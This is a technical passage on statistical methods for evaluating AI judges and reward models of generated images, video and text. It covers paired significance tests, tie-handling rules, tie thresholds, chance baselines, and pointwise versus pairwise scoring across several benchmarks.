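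Neither number accounts for the effect of the judge's instructions. Qwen3-VL-235B scored 62.0% for Hu and colleagues and 66.6% for Kan and colleagues on the same benchmark, so the choice of pairs can't explain the difference of 46 pairs. GPT-5.4 scored three points below GPT-5, but the two scores come from different papers, so they are weak evidence that the newer model is a worse judge.

### Comparing two judges on the same pairs

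GPT-5's interval on MMRB2 runs from about 67.7% to 73.3%, and Gemini 3 Pro's from 71.7% to 77.1%. Their overlap doesn't settle whether Gemini 3 Pro is better, because both models judged the same pairs and a hard batch would have lowered both scores. The difference between their accuracies depends only on the pairs where exactly one of them is right.

McNemar's test, a standard method for paired yes-or-no results, uses only those pairs. Let b be the number that only judge 1 gets right and c the number that only judge 2 gets right (this c is a count, unlike the share above). If the judges are equally accurate, each of the b + c pairs is as likely to favor one as the other, like a fair coin. The test asks how often a fair coin would give a split at least as lopsided as the real one. For large counts, a good approximation is

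$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c}$$

and a value above 3.84 corresponds to a probability below 5%.

Here is an invented example with 100 pairs. In both cases judge 1 scores 72% and judge 2 scores 63%.

| | Case 1 | Case 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 60 | 42 |
| Only judge 1 right (b) | 12 | 30 |
| Only judge 2 right (c) | 3 | 21 |
| Both wrong | 25 | 7 |
| Chance of so lopsided a split from a fair coin | 3.5% | about 26% |

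In case 1 the judges mostly agree, and when they disagree, judge 1 is right four times out of five, which is fairly good evidence that it is better. In case 2 they disagree on half the pairs, and a nine-pair lead could easily be luck. The accuracies are the same in both cases, so a results table would not show the difference.

GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro are 39 pairs apart if we treat each score as one verdict per pair. If their errors were unrelated, they would differ on about 400 pairs, and McNemar's test would give a p-value of about 5%. If they differed on only 199, the p-value would be 0.6%. Judges tend to fail on the same difficult pairs, so the gap is probably real. The 38-pair gain that Gemini 3.1 Pro got from its rubric is probably real too, since a model should give mostly the same verdicts with and without extra instructions. The seven-pair gap between Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro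 is too small to conclude anything. With two verdicts per pair, a paired t-test on the pair scores can replace McNemar's test.

Sometimes the judges' total scores are enough to tell whether a difference between them could easily be due to chance. In *Enhancing Spatial Understanding in Image Generation via Reward Modeling*, Tang, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested judges on 365 pairs in which one image gets the positions of objects wrong. They write that their own model, SpatialScore, surpasses leading proprietary models. It was right on 95.8% of the pairs, Gemini 2.5 Pro on 95.1% and GPT-5 on 89.0%. SpatialScore's lead over Gemini 2.5 Pro is about three pairs. Even in the most favorable case, where the two differ only on those three pairs, the result is no stronger than three tosses of a fair coin all landing the same way, which happens 25% of the time. So no paired test on this data could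 establish that SpatialScore is better than Gemini 2.5 Pro. Its lead over GPT-5 is about 25 pairs, which is statistically significant even in the least favorable case, where the two never fail on the same pair.

### Asking the same judge several times

One way to try to improve a judge is to ask it repeatedly and take the majority verdict. Hu and colleagues tested this with up to nine judgments per example, on 300 examples from each of MMRB2's four tasks. With nine votes, GPT-4o, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro gained roughly 0.8 to 1.2 points in accuracy. Gemini 2.5 Pro gained the most, rising from 71.3% to 72.5%. The Qwen3-VL models didn't improve measurably.

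These gains are small compared with what voting would produce if the errors were random. If each vote independently had a 71.3% chance of being right on every pair, the majority of nine votes would be right about 92% of the time. The real gain of 1.2 points suggests that the judge mostly gives the same verdict each time, including when it is wrong. Voting can correct a wrong verdict only on pairs that the judge usually gets right.

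Voting can't remove position bias either, unless the order changes between votes. The Qwen3.5 model that reversed 60.9% of its verdicts after a swap would mostly give the same biased answer if asked the same question nine times. So a second judgment is usually more useful with the order swapped than as a repeat.

### More than two images

Some benchmarks require more than a choice between two images, which changes the chance level. In *EditReward*, Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) built a test in which the judge ranks two, three or four edited versions of a picture. An answer counts only if every pairwise relation is right, and there are six such relations among four images. Without ties, a random ranking would be right 50%, 16.7% and 4.2% of the time for two, three and four images. Wu and colleagues report lower figures for random answers, 25.8%, 11.3% and 1.4%, probably because the labels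 include ties, which gives a guesser more ways to be wrong. Their figures are also imprecise, since the percentages for four images are consistent with a test of 148 items, of which the random judge got two right.

GPT-5 was right on 57.5% of the two-image items, 38.5% of the three-image items and 12.8% of the four-image items. Wu and colleagues think the harder items reveal trouble with reasoning over multiple candidates. But some decline is inevitable, because one wrong relation between two images makes the whole ranking wrong. If GPT-5 had an independent 57.5% chance of getting each of the six relations among four images right, it would rank only 3.6% of those items correctly, so its actual decline is smaller than this simple model predicts. Small differences between models mean little here too, since Gemini 2.5 Flash's 12.2% on the four-image items is just one fewer correct item than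 GPT-5 had.

Picking the best item is easier than ranking them all. In *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for judges of text, most questions have one correct answer and three wrong ones, so guessing gets 25%. Malik and colleagues prefer this lower chance level because it leaves more room for improvement and makes it easier to distinguish low scores on difficult topics from guessing.

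Scores from this format aren't comparable with pairwise accuracy. The Bradley-Terry model extends to four answers. If the correct one has a score lead of d over each of the others, the probability that the judge picks it is

$$P = \frac{e^{d}}{e^{d} + 3}$$

A judge that would get 70% of the corresponding pairs right then picks the best of four 44% of the time, and a judge that would get 90% right picks it 75% of the time. Models scored about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on its predecessor, which used pairs. The new questions are probably harder, but for a judge with 90% pairwise accuracy, the change from pairs to sets of four could alone account for 15 of those points.

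## How ties are counted and why the rule changes the ranking

The accuracy formula in the previous section works only if every pair has a winner and the judge always names one, so human ties and predicted ties each need a separate rule. MMRB2 removes human ties, but a benchmark that does this still needs a rule for remaining pairs in which the judge gives both images the same score.

### Four rules for predicted ties

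Among the pairs where people picked a winner, let w be the share on which the judge picks the same winner, l the share on which it picks the loser, and t the share on which it predicts a tie, so w + l + t = 1.

| Rule for a predicted tie | Score |
|---|---|
| Count it as wrong | w |
| Give half credit | w + t/2 |
| Break it at random | w + t/2 on average |
| Drop it from the denominator | w / (w + l) |

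Breaking ties at random gives the same accuracy on average as half credit but adds noise, so there is little reason to do it. With 400 predicted ties among 1,000 pairs, the random choices alone give the number of correct pairs a standard deviation of 10, or one percentage point of accuracy.

The best rule depends on what happens to a tie when someone uses the judge. If software has to keep one of two images with equal scores, it in effect chooses at random, so giving ties half credit predicts how often it will be right. If a person reviews every tied pair, the relevant numbers are accuracy on the decided pairs and the share of pairs the person has to review. Counting ties as wrong makes sense when the benchmark tests whether the judge can detect a difference.

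Dropping ties is the easiest rule to exploit, because a judge can raise its accuracy by declaring a tie whenever a pair is hard. A judge that scores images on a coarse scale can benefit even if it wasn't designed to, because it tends to give equal scores to images of similar quality, and those are the pairs it would most often get wrong.

*Think Before You Score* (Bai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) drops predicted ties from its main results and gives them half credit in an appendix. Its Thinking Reward Model (TRM) writes a checklist for each image, then scores each image separately from 0 to 10. On MMRB2's text-to-image pairs, TRM gave both images the same score 20.7% of the time. Its accuracy was 67.9% when those ties were dropped and 63.9% when they received half credit.

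Giving ties half credit changes the paper's conclusions. In the main results, TRM beats GPT-4.1 (65.8%), Qwen3-VL-32B (64.1%) and its base model, Qwen3.5-9B, when that model judges pairwise (64.5%). With half credit, TRM falls behind all three. On the arena votes, half credit lowers TRM from 71.2% to 68.4%, which puts it behind HPSv3 (70.8%) but still well above GPT-4.1.

The main results drop ties, which helps TRM against judges that never tie but reduces its measured lead over the base model when that model also judges pointwise. The base model gave equal scores on 56.6% of the MMRB2 pairs. TRM's lead over it is 8.5 points when ties are dropped and 10.4 points when they get half credit. If ties counted as wrong, the lead would be about 28 points, because the base model would be right on only about 26% of all pairs.

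### The GenArena experiment

In the GenArena paper, Li and colleagues draw a strong conclusion from an experiment in which Qwen3-VL-8B judged pairs of images and could choose A, B or a tie. The table compares its answers with the human votes.

| Human vote | Judge picks A | Judge picks B | Judge predicts a tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| A is better | 55.8% | 6.2% | 37.9% |
| B is better | 6.8% | 54.0% | 39.2% |
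| Tie | 17.8% | 16.8% | 65.4% |

On pairs where humans picked a winner, the judge was right 54.9% of the time, wrong about 6.5% of the time and predicted a tie 38.5% of the time. Li and colleagues call this tendency to predict ties a "laziness bias". When they removed the tie option, accuracy on the same pairs rose to 83.9%. They present the 29-point gain as proof that forcing a choice is essential.

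Most of that gain comes from counting predicted ties as wrong.

| Rule for predicted ties | With a tie option | Forced choice | Gain from forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as wrong | 54.9% | 83.9% | +29.0 |
| Half credit | 74.2% | 83.9% | +9.7 |
| Drop | 89.4% | 83.9% | −5.5 |

The half-credit row is the fairest measure of what forcing a choice adds, because it compares the forced answers with coin tosses on the same pairs. If the judge kept its answers on the pairs it had already decided, it must have got about 75% of the others right when it had to choose. The tie option therefore discarded useful information about those pairs. This supports forcing a choice, but the benefit is about 10 points, not 29.

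The 89.4% covers only the pairs on which the judge picked a winner. It chose the tie option on the pairs it found harder, so its accuracy on the remaining pairs was higher than its accuracy on all pairs.

The judge predicted a tie on 65.4% of the human ties, compared with 38.5% of the pairs that had a winner, so its ties partly track which pairs people find equal and "laziness" doesn't fully explain them. The judge needs a larger difference than people do before it names a winner. A judge that is forced to choose a winner gets every human tie wrong. If each human tie the judge identifies earns a point, the tie option gives the higher score once human ties make up more than about 31% of the pairs. At 40%, the score would be 59.1% with the option and 50.3% without it.

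GenArena shows the judge each pair of images in both orders and makes it choose a winner each time. If the two choices conflict, GenArena still records a tie, which counts as half a win for each generator in its ratings.

The experiment is probably weak evidence about text-to-image judging, because the images seem to have been edits of existing pictures. Li and colleagues say only that the pairs come from GenAI-Bench, and they cite the dataset of compositional prompts, which has no edited images. But 83.9% is exactly the accuracy they report elsewhere for this judge on GenAI-Bench's image-editing pairs, compared with 60.5% on the image-generation pairs. So they almost certainly used the image-editing part of the arena votes. Since the judge is so much less accurate on text-to-image pairs, it would probably gain less there from having to pick a winner.

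### Coarse scores and the IsoVRBench rankings

Many predicted ties come from a judge's scoring scale. *IsoVRBench* (Li, He and colleagues, October 2026), a benchmark for judges of generated video, shows how much this can affect a ranking. Each pair contains a generated clip and a worse version of it, made for example by shuffling its segments, repeating frames so that the motion stutters, or using a weaker generator for the same prompt. The original is always the correct answer, so the answer key has no ties. The benchmark has 1,000 pairs for each of eight kinds of change.

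The main results count predicted ties as wrong, while an appendix excludes them. The table shows all nine reward models, with ranks in parentheses.

| Reward model | Predicted ties | Ties count as wrong | Ties dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| VideoReward | 0% | 73.3% (1) | 73.6% (1) |
| PickScore | 0% | 69.7% (2) | 69.7% (5) |
| UnifiedReward-Flex-9B | 2% | 68.4% (3) | 69.8% (4) |
| UnifiedReward-2.0-8B | 2% | 68.1% (4) | 69.5% (6) |
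| VideoScore v1 | 7% | 66.2% (5) | 70.3% (3) |
| VideoScore v1.1 | 5% | 64.5% (6) | 67.5% (7) |
| VisionReward | 21% | 58.0% (7) | 71.3% (2) |
| VideoScore2 | 27% | 47.9% (8) | 64.8% (8) |
| LiFT | 61% | 19.5% (9) | 50.7% (9) |

Excluding ties from the denominator moves VisionReward from seventh to second. PickScore's own score doesn't change, but it falls from second to fifth because other models overtake it. If each tie earned half credit, VisionReward would score about 68.5% and rank sixth, so its second place depends on excluding the 20% of pairs that it scored as ties.

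VisionReward's change in rank is more meaningful than PickScore's. VisionReward's score changes by 13 points, whereas PickScore's rank changes mostly because several models have very close scores. Third and sixth place are only 0.8 points apart, and the margin of error on 8,000 pairs is about one point either way.

When ties count as wrong, LiFT's accuracy is 19.5%, far below the 50% expected from guessing. The figure is this low because LiFT ties on 61.3% of pairs, not because it usually scores the worse clip higher. When it does pick a winner, its accuracy is close to chance. It uses only ten different scores and gives 40% of all clips a score of 0.9, whereas PickScore and VideoReward each produce about 15,000 different scores. Li, He and colleagues calculate that LiFT would tie on 25.8% of pairs if its scores for the two clips were unrelated. The actual rate is higher because the clips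 in a pair share a prompt and much of their content.

GenArena reports a similar result for images. When Qwen3-VL-8B scored edited images one at a time from 0 to 10, it ordered 58.3% of the pairs correctly and 18.2% incorrectly, and gave tied scores to the other 23.5%. Its accuracy is 58.3% if ties count as wrong, 70.1% if they get half credit, and 76.2% if they are left out.

A prompted VLM assigns probabilities to other digits besides the one it prints, so these ties can often be removed without changing the model by using the expected digit, which is the average of the digits weighted by their probabilities. Suppose the VLM gives 7 a probability of 60% and 8 a probability of 40% for one image, and 90% and 10% for another. It will usually print 7 for both, but the expected digits are 7.4 and 7.1. Li, He and colleagues found that with the printed digit, Qwen3-VL-8B tied on 47% to 54% of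 pairs and GPT-4.1 on 17% to 20%. With the expected digit, both tied on less than 1%. Asking Qwen3-VL-8B for a number with two decimals didn't help, since it used only nine different values and still tied on 54% of pairs.

A judge's tie rate can depend on how the researcher reads its score. Two papers could test the same model on the same pairs with the same instructions and get very different accuracies if only one used the printed digits and counted ties as wrong.

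### Giving credit for human ties

Removing pairs that people marked as ties simplifies scoring, but it leaves no test of whether a judge can recognize when people find two images equally good. The alternative is three-way accuracy (A, B or tie), the exact-match rule from the five-pair example at the start.

The most careful argument for it comes from machine translation, where researchers have the same problem of comparing automatic scores with human ones. Deutsch, Foster and Freitag (2023), in *Ties Matter*, examined the measure that the field's main annual competition had used for years, Kendall's tau. Tau looks at every pair of translations and counts how many the metric puts in the same order as people do (C) and how many in the opposite order (D). Without ties, it is

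$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{C + D}$$

and it runs from −1 to 1. The competition used several versions over the years, which treat ties differently. The 2013 version ignored every pair with a tie on either side. The version used in most years ignored human ties but treated a metric's tie as if it were the wrong order. None of them gave a metric credit for predicting a human tie.

Deutsch and colleagues show the problem with six translations and two invented metrics.

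| | Six scores | Tau, 2013 version | Three-way accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 2 | | |
| Metric 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 2, 1 | 0.78 | 93% |
| Metric 2 | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 1.00 | 60% |

Six translations make 15 pairs, and people scored six of those pairs as ties. Metric 1 gets all six ties right and makes one mistake, reversing the last two translations. Metric 2 gives the two translations in each tied pair different scores, but tau leaves those pairs out, so Metric 2 gets a perfect score.

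The choice of measure also changed the ranking of real metrics. On English-to-German translations, a prompted GPT-4 came first of 18 under the version of tau used in 2022 and fifteenth under the version used in most earlier years. It gave equal scores to about 70% of pairs, so penalizing every tie lowered its rank sharply. It came sixth under three-way accuracy, after an adjustment for metrics that rarely tie.

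They also found a loophole similar to the one in dropping ties. The 2022 competition computed tau for each source sentence and averaged the results. If a metric gave every translation of a sentence the same score, tau was undefined and the sentence was left out of that metric's average. A metric called MaTESe averaged 0.281 over 773 sentences, while Metric-X averaged 0.270 over 1,133. On the 773 sentences counted for MaTESe, Metric-X averaged 0.296, which was higher than MaTESe's 0.281.

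Three-way accuracy relies on human ties reflecting equal quality, which is more plausible in this translation data than in some image data. For the translations, experts counted errors, and most ties were between translations with no errors. In the arena votes for images, a tie is one visitor's click. Researchers who want three labels also have to decide how to treat votes that both images are bad, since two bad images may not be equally bad.

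### Choosing a tie threshold

Three-way accuracy is unfair to a judge like PickScore, whose scores are so fine-grained that two images almost never get the same one, so it earns almost no credit on pairs that humans rate as ties. Deutsch and colleagues address this with tie calibration, which counts a pair as a predicted tie if its two scores differ by less than a threshold, ε. They try every score difference in the data as a possible ε and keep the one that gives the highest three-way accuracy.

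Here is an invented example with six pairs, sorted by score difference.

| Pair | Score for A | Score for B | Difference | Human label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.4 | 6.2 | 0.2 | tie |
| 2 | 5.1 | 5.6 | 0.5 | tie |
| 3 | 7.0 | 6.3 | 0.7 | B |
| 4 | 4.8 | 5.7 | 0.9 | B |
| 5 | 7.9 | 6.3 | 1.6 | A |
| 6 | 8.2 | 5.8 | 2.4 | A |

Without a threshold, the judge gets pairs 4, 5 and 6 right, for a score of 3 out of 6. A threshold of 0.6 turns pairs 1 and 2 into ties and raises the score to 5. A threshold of 0.8 also turns pair 3 into a tie, but the score stays at 5 because the judge was already wrong about that pair. At 1.0, pair 4 becomes a tie too, and the score falls to 4. A threshold high enough to make every pair a tie lowers it to 2.

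The best threshold depends on the data as well as the judge. If people had picked a winner in all six pairs, no threshold could have raised the score, since a predicted tie would never be right. Deutsch and colleagues saw this dependence when they chose a threshold on one year's translations and applied it to another's. For English to German, the threshold carried over fairly well, and accuracy changed by about 2% of its value. It did not carry over well for Chinese to English, where the share of human ties was 23% in one year and 41% in the other. In the year with fewer ties, predicting ties had almost no benefit.

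They nonetheless recommend choosing the threshold on the test data. They argue that every metric then gets the best threshold for that data, so no metric scores lower because its developers chose a poor one. This is reasonable for ranking judges, but the resulting accuracy is a best case, and someone who has to fix a threshold before seeing any labels should expect lower accuracy. On a small benchmark, some of the accuracy will also come from the threshold fitting that sample by chance. Choosing the threshold on half of the pairs and scoring the other half removes this chance gain. It also gives a realistic estimate of the accuracy a user will get, if the user's images have about the same share of ties as the benchmark.

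A single threshold has other limits. It treats a difference of 0.5 as equally important at the top and bottom of the scale, and it can produce inconsistent ties. With scores of 6.0, 6.4 and 6.8 and a threshold of 0.6, the first image ties with the second and the second with the third, but the third beats the first.

### What guessing scores when ties count

A judge that picks at random among A, B and tie is right one third of the time. A judge that knows nothing about the images can usually do better, so one third is usually too low a figure for chance.

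Let p be the share of human ties, and suppose A and B win equally often. A judge that predicts a tie on a share q of the pairs, regardless of the images, and guesses A or B on the rest has an expected accuracy of

$$q\,p + (1-q)\,\frac{1-p}{2}$$

This is a straight line in q, so the best strategy is at one end: always predict a tie, or never do so. The chance level is therefore

$$\max\left(p,\; \frac{1-p}{2}\right)$$

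If the pairs that aren't ties split evenly between the two options, a judge that always gives the most common answer has an accuracy of one third only when a third of the pairs are ties. Its accuracy is 40% with 20% ties and 60% with 60% ties. In the English-to-German data, where slightly over half of the pairs were ties, a metric that predicted only ties got 53.4%, and the best real metric got 60.5%.

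The half-point rule that Kirstain and colleagues use has a different chance level. Always predicting a tie earns a full point on human ties and half a point on everything else, for an average of (1 + p)/2, where p is the fraction of pairs that are human ties. If 20% of pairs are ties, always predicting a tie scores 60%, while guessing a winner every time scores 50%.

*Improving Video Generation with Human Feedback* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) includes a random baseline that can be used to check the three-way formula. Liu, Liu and colleagues developed VideoReward, the top model on IsoVRBench, and tested it with the threshold search from *Ties Matter*. One of their test sets was the video part of the arena votes, with 1,891 pairs. Li, He and colleagues removed the ties from the same set and had 1,270 pairs left, so the share of ties, p, is about 33%, and the formula gives a chance accuracy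 of 33.6%. The random baseline scored 33.7%.

The other test set was VideoGen-RewardBench, which Liu and colleagues built from newer videos. Annotators compared each pair overall and on visual quality, motion and match to the prompt. The tie shares below are estimated from the random baseline and the scores of the weakest judges.

| Question | Estimated human ties | Random baseline | VideoReward | Lead over baseline |
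|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 16% | 41.9% | 61.3% | 19.4 |
| Match to the prompt | 25% | 37.3% | 53.8% | 16.5 |
| Visual quality | 47% | 47.4% | 59.7% | 12.3 |
| Motion | 59% | 59.1% | 66.0% | 6.9 |

VideoReward is most accurate on motion, but motion is also where it improves least on always predicting a tie. Three rival models scored 59% on motion, within 0.1 points of that baseline, so their accuracy is no evidence that they can judge motion. The estimated share of ties is least certain for the overall question, because Li, He and colleagues' count of untied pairs would make it 21% and put chance near 40%. The two teams may have used different versions of the data.

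LiFT scored 39.1% on the overall question, below the random baseline, even though it scored 57.3% when Liu and colleagues left out human ties. This is probably because its coarse scores produce too many ties. The threshold search can help a judge that ties too rarely by counting small score differences as ties, but it has no way to break the ties of a judge that ties too often.

### Training a judge on ties

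Liu and colleagues also trained VideoReward on human ties. They used an extension of the Bradley-Terry model with a constant θ, larger than 1, that makes room for a third outcome:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + \theta e^{r_B}}, \qquad P(B \succ A) = \frac{e^{r_B}}{e^{r_B} + \theta e^{r_A}}$$

The remaining probability goes to a tie. When θ = 1, ties have zero probability and the formula is the ordinary Bradley-Terry model. Liu and colleagues set θ to 5. Equal scores then give a 67% chance of a tie, and a tie remains the most likely outcome until the scores are about 1.5 apart. This gives the judge a threshold for ties that doesn't depend on the test data, although they still searched for a threshold when they measured accuracy.

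This model ranks above or below an ordinary Bradley-Terry model trained under the same settings, depending on whether human ties count.

| | Visual quality, ties included | Visual quality, ties excluded | Motion, ties included | Motion, ties excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Bradley-Terry | 52.3% | 77.1% | 59.4% | 73.5% |
| With ties | 60.5% | 76.3% | 64.6% | 72.4% |

The ordinary model leads on both questions by about one point when human ties are removed, but the other model leads by 8.2 and 5.2 points when they are included. The ordinary model often gave quite different scores to videos that people had called equal, and no threshold could separate those pairs from the ones where people preferred one video. On the overall question and on match to the prompt, where human ties are rarer, the two models were within a point of each other whether or not ties were counted.

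### Testing equal answers without a threshold

RewardBench 2, the benchmark for judges of text by Malik and colleagues, has a subset called Ties that tests the same ability without asking the judge to predict a tie. Its questions have several equally correct answers. A request to name a color of the rainbow, for example, has seven correct answers and any number of wrong ones. The judge scores each answer separately, and a good judge should score every correct answer above every wrong one and give the correct ones similar scores.

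The second requirement needs some definition of "little", since reward models use different scales. Malik and colleagues compare two gaps in the judge's own scores. One is the distance from the lowest-scoring correct answer down to the highest-scoring wrong answer. The other is the distance between the highest and lowest correct answers. The first should be larger:

$$\min(\text{correct}) - \max(\text{wrong}) \;>\; \max(\text{correct}) - \min(\text{correct})$$

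Suppose a judge scores three correct answers 7.9, 7.4 and 7.2, and the highest-scoring wrong answer gets 6.1. The judge passes because the gap between the lowest correct score and the wrong one, 1.1, is larger than the spread among the correct scores, 0.7. If the first correct answer had scored 9.0, the spread would be 1.8 and the judge would fail, even though it would still rank every correct answer above every wrong one and so pass an ordinary accuracy test. Multiplying all the scores by ten wouldn't change either result, so the rule doesn't need a separate threshold for each judge.

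The distinction matters in training because a generator that learns from the second judge has a strong incentive to give the first answer every time, even though the other two are just as good. An equivalent image judge would always score one style or composition higher when people have no preference, which would push a generator toward making similar pictures. Testing for this would take several images per prompt that people consider equally good and at least one that they consider worse. Many of the pairs that image benchmarks now discard as human ties could supply the equally good images.

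## Scoring images one at a time or comparing two

Many of the predicted ties in the previous section came from judges that score each image alone. A researcher can switch a prompted VLM to pairwise judging without changing its parameters, by sending both images in one call instead of making a separate call for each. In GenArena, Li and colleagues ask the model to compare the images on four criteria and then give a number from 1 to 6, where 1 to 3 favor image B and 4 to 6 favor image A. The scale has no midpoint, so every answer favors one image.

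Pointwise judging loses information when scores are coarse, and also when the model's scale drifts between calls. The model scores each image without seeing its earlier scores, so it may deduct one point for a flaw in one call and two points for the same flaw in the next. Some differences are also hard to notice in a single image. A model may accept a slightly malformed hand that it would reject next to a normal one.

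### What GenArena found

Li and colleagues tested four small models by having them score images one at a time (pointwise) and compare two images (pairwise). The table shows how often each model agreed with the human choice, with pointwise results first. EditScore-Bench is a set of human-labeled pairs of edited images.

| Judge | GenAI-Bench, image generation | GenAI-Bench, image editing | EditScore-Bench |
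|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 49.1% → 60.5% | 73.4% → 83.9% | 58.3% → 83.7% |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 48.2% → 54.7% | 73.2% → 81.3% | 68.3% → 87.2% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 50.7% → 61.9% | 66.4% → 83.1% | 53.4% → 75.0% |
| UnifiedReward (8B) | 64.2% → 67.0% | 81.5% → 82.5% | 75.0% → 73.3% |

UnifiedReward did slightly worse on EditScore-Bench when it compared pairs, and it gained little on the other two image sets, although Li and colleagues call the advantage of pairwise judging universal. Comparing pairs may have helped it so little on images because its developers trained it to give scores. A related version gave tied scores to only 2% of the video pairs in IsoVRBench, so it had few ties to resolve. This can't be the whole explanation, since UnifiedReward gained 5.2 and 9.5 points on two sets of video pairs.

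*GEditBench v2* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) also compared the two formats on edited images. All four VLMs tested agreed better with people when comparing pairs, whether they were judging instruction following, visual quality or how well the edit left the rest of the picture unchanged. The judge's instructions have to be worded differently for each format, so some of the gain in both studies could come from better wording.

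Li and colleagues also conclude that pairwise judging lets small open models beat the best proprietary ones. On EditScore-Bench, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 83.7% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 72.2%, but Gemini rated images one at a time. Kan and colleagues ran all their prompted judges pairwise on this benchmark. On overall quality, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 79.6%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 77.4% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 84.1%. Qwen3-VL-8B still beat Gemini 2.5 Pro, but by about 2 points instead of 11.5.

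### How much of the gain comes from ties

When Qwen3-VL-8B scores images one at a time, its accuracy on image generation is 49.1%. This is below chance, which suggests that ties counted as wrong. Ties did count as wrong on EditScore-Bench, where the model gave both images the same score in 23.5% of pairs. Giving half credit for ties would raise its accuracy on that benchmark from 58.3% to 70.1%, and would reduce the gain from pairwise judging from 25.4 points to 13.6.

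The gain on image generation could be even more fragile. If Qwen3-VL-8B also tied on about 23% of those pairs, half credit for ties would raise its pointwise accuracy to about 60.5%, and the gain would disappear.

The TRM paper by Bai and colleagues gives two GenAI-Bench scores for another model, Qwen3.5-9B, on the same kind of votes: 58.9% as the baseline for their own judge and 66.1% among the general models. The 58.9% is pointwise accuracy with ties dropped. The 66.1% is almost certainly pairwise accuracy, for two reasons. In the equivalent list for image editing, the general models' MMRB2 scores match those from a separate test in which the models compared each pair in both orders. Kan and colleagues also got a similar GenAI-Bench score for Qwen3.5-9B, 63.3%, using pairwise instructions.

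The next table shows how many points each model gained from pairwise judging under three ways of counting its pointwise ties.

| Judge and test set | Pairwise accuracy | Gain, ties count as wrong | Gain, half credit | Gain, ties dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B, EditScore-Bench | 83.7% | 25.4 | 13.6 | 7.5 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, GenAI-Bench | 66.1% | about 32 | 11.5 | 7.2 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, MMRB2 | 64.5% | about 39 | 11.0 | 5.1 |

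Giving ties half credit is again the fairest comparison, and under it, pairwise judging improves these small models' scores by 11 to 14 points in all three cases. Counting ties as wrong can double or triple the apparent benefit.

### Whether a judge agrees with itself

Li and colleagues also had Qwen3-VL-8B judge the same pairs five times with identical inputs. They converted each result to A, B or a tie and measured the agreement between runs with Krippendorff's alpha:

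$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Here $D_o$ is the observed disagreement, the share of cases in which two runs give different verdicts on the same pair. $D_e$ is the disagreement expected if the verdicts did not depend on the images. Suppose a judge picks A on 40% of pairs, B on 40% and a tie on 20%. Two unrelated verdicts would match with probability 0.4² + 0.4² + 0.2² = 0.36, so $D_e$ is 0.64. If two runs differ on 16% of pairs, alpha is 1 − 0.16/0.64 = 0.75.

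Alpha rose from 0.73 with pointwise judging to 0.86 with pairwise judging on GenAI-Bench, and from 0.58 to 0.71 on EditScore-Bench. This is consistent with the pointwise scale drifting between calls. Coarse scores probably also lower pointwise alpha. If both images usually get a 7, a single 8 turns a tie into a win, and this version of alpha weights that change as heavily as a complete reversal.

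A high alpha doesn't mean that a judge is accurate, or that its verdicts are stable in other respects. The inputs were identical in all five runs, so consistently favoring the first image wouldn't lower a judge's alpha. Pointwise judging has no position bias, since the model sees only one image. When Bai and colleagues swapped the images, Qwen3-VL-8B's pairwise verdict changed on 44.1% of MMRB2's editing pairs.

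### What pairwise judging costs

With N images for a prompt, pointwise judging takes N calls. Comparing every pair takes N(N − 1)/2 calls, or twice that if the judge sees each pair in both orders.

| Images | Pointwise calls | Every pair, one order | Every pair, both orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 8 | 8 | 28 | 56 |
| 24 | 24 | 276 | 552 |

Pairwise judging takes no more compute when there are only two images, but compute matters in reinforcement learning, where the generator makes many images for each prompt. Bai and colleagues used 24 images per prompt to train the generator BAGEL. Each pairwise call also processes two images instead of one.

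*IRPM* (Song, Xie and colleagues, 2026) measured how much time judges of text take. Their pointwise judge took 210 seconds per training step, while a pairwise judge took 560. The pointwise judge took 22 hours longer to train, but using it to train another model then saved 61 hours.

Pairwise judging can be done with fewer comparisons. A knockout tournament finds a winner in N − 1 comparisons, and comparing every image with one reference image takes about the same number. But as Bai and colleagues point out, an image's reward then depends on which images it was compared with. The number of comparisons is less of a problem for a leaderboard. Jiang and colleagues note that once there is a pool of n generators, adding a new one takes only n comparisons per prompt.

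### Circular preferences

Pairwise verdicts can contradict each other even if the judge applies the same rule every time. Here are three invented images for one prompt, with scores from 1 to 3 on three criteria.

| Image | Match to prompt | Realism | Composition | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 2 | 1 | 6 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| C | 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 |

Suppose a pairwise judge compares images A, B and C on prompt match, realism and composition, and prefers whichever image in a pair is better on more criteria. A beats B on prompt match and realism, B beats C on prompt match and composition, and C beats A on realism and composition. Each image has one win and one loss, so there is no best image.

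A knockout tournament would hide this problem by producing a winner that depends on which images meet first. If A and B meet first, A wins that match but loses to C, so C wins the tournament. A wins the tournament if B and C meet first, and B wins it if A and C meet first. A pointwise judge that added up the criteria would give all three images a 6 and report a tie. Pointwise scores can be wrong or change between runs, but any one set of them puts the images in a consistent order.

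Cycles can also come from random errors. A judge that flipped a coin for each of the three comparisons would produce a cycle 25% of the time. But some cycles reflect real preferences. If the three criteria in the table were three people ranking the images, a majority would prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, which no set of scores can represent.

### Uses for an absolute score

A pairwise comparison shows which image is better, but not whether either is good enough to use. Pointwise scores can show this if the scale has a fixed meaning. In Bai and colleagues' instructions, 0 means completely unusable, 5 means partially usable, and 8 means generally usable with minor defects. A developer could therefore discard every image that scores below 8, or use the score as a reward in training.

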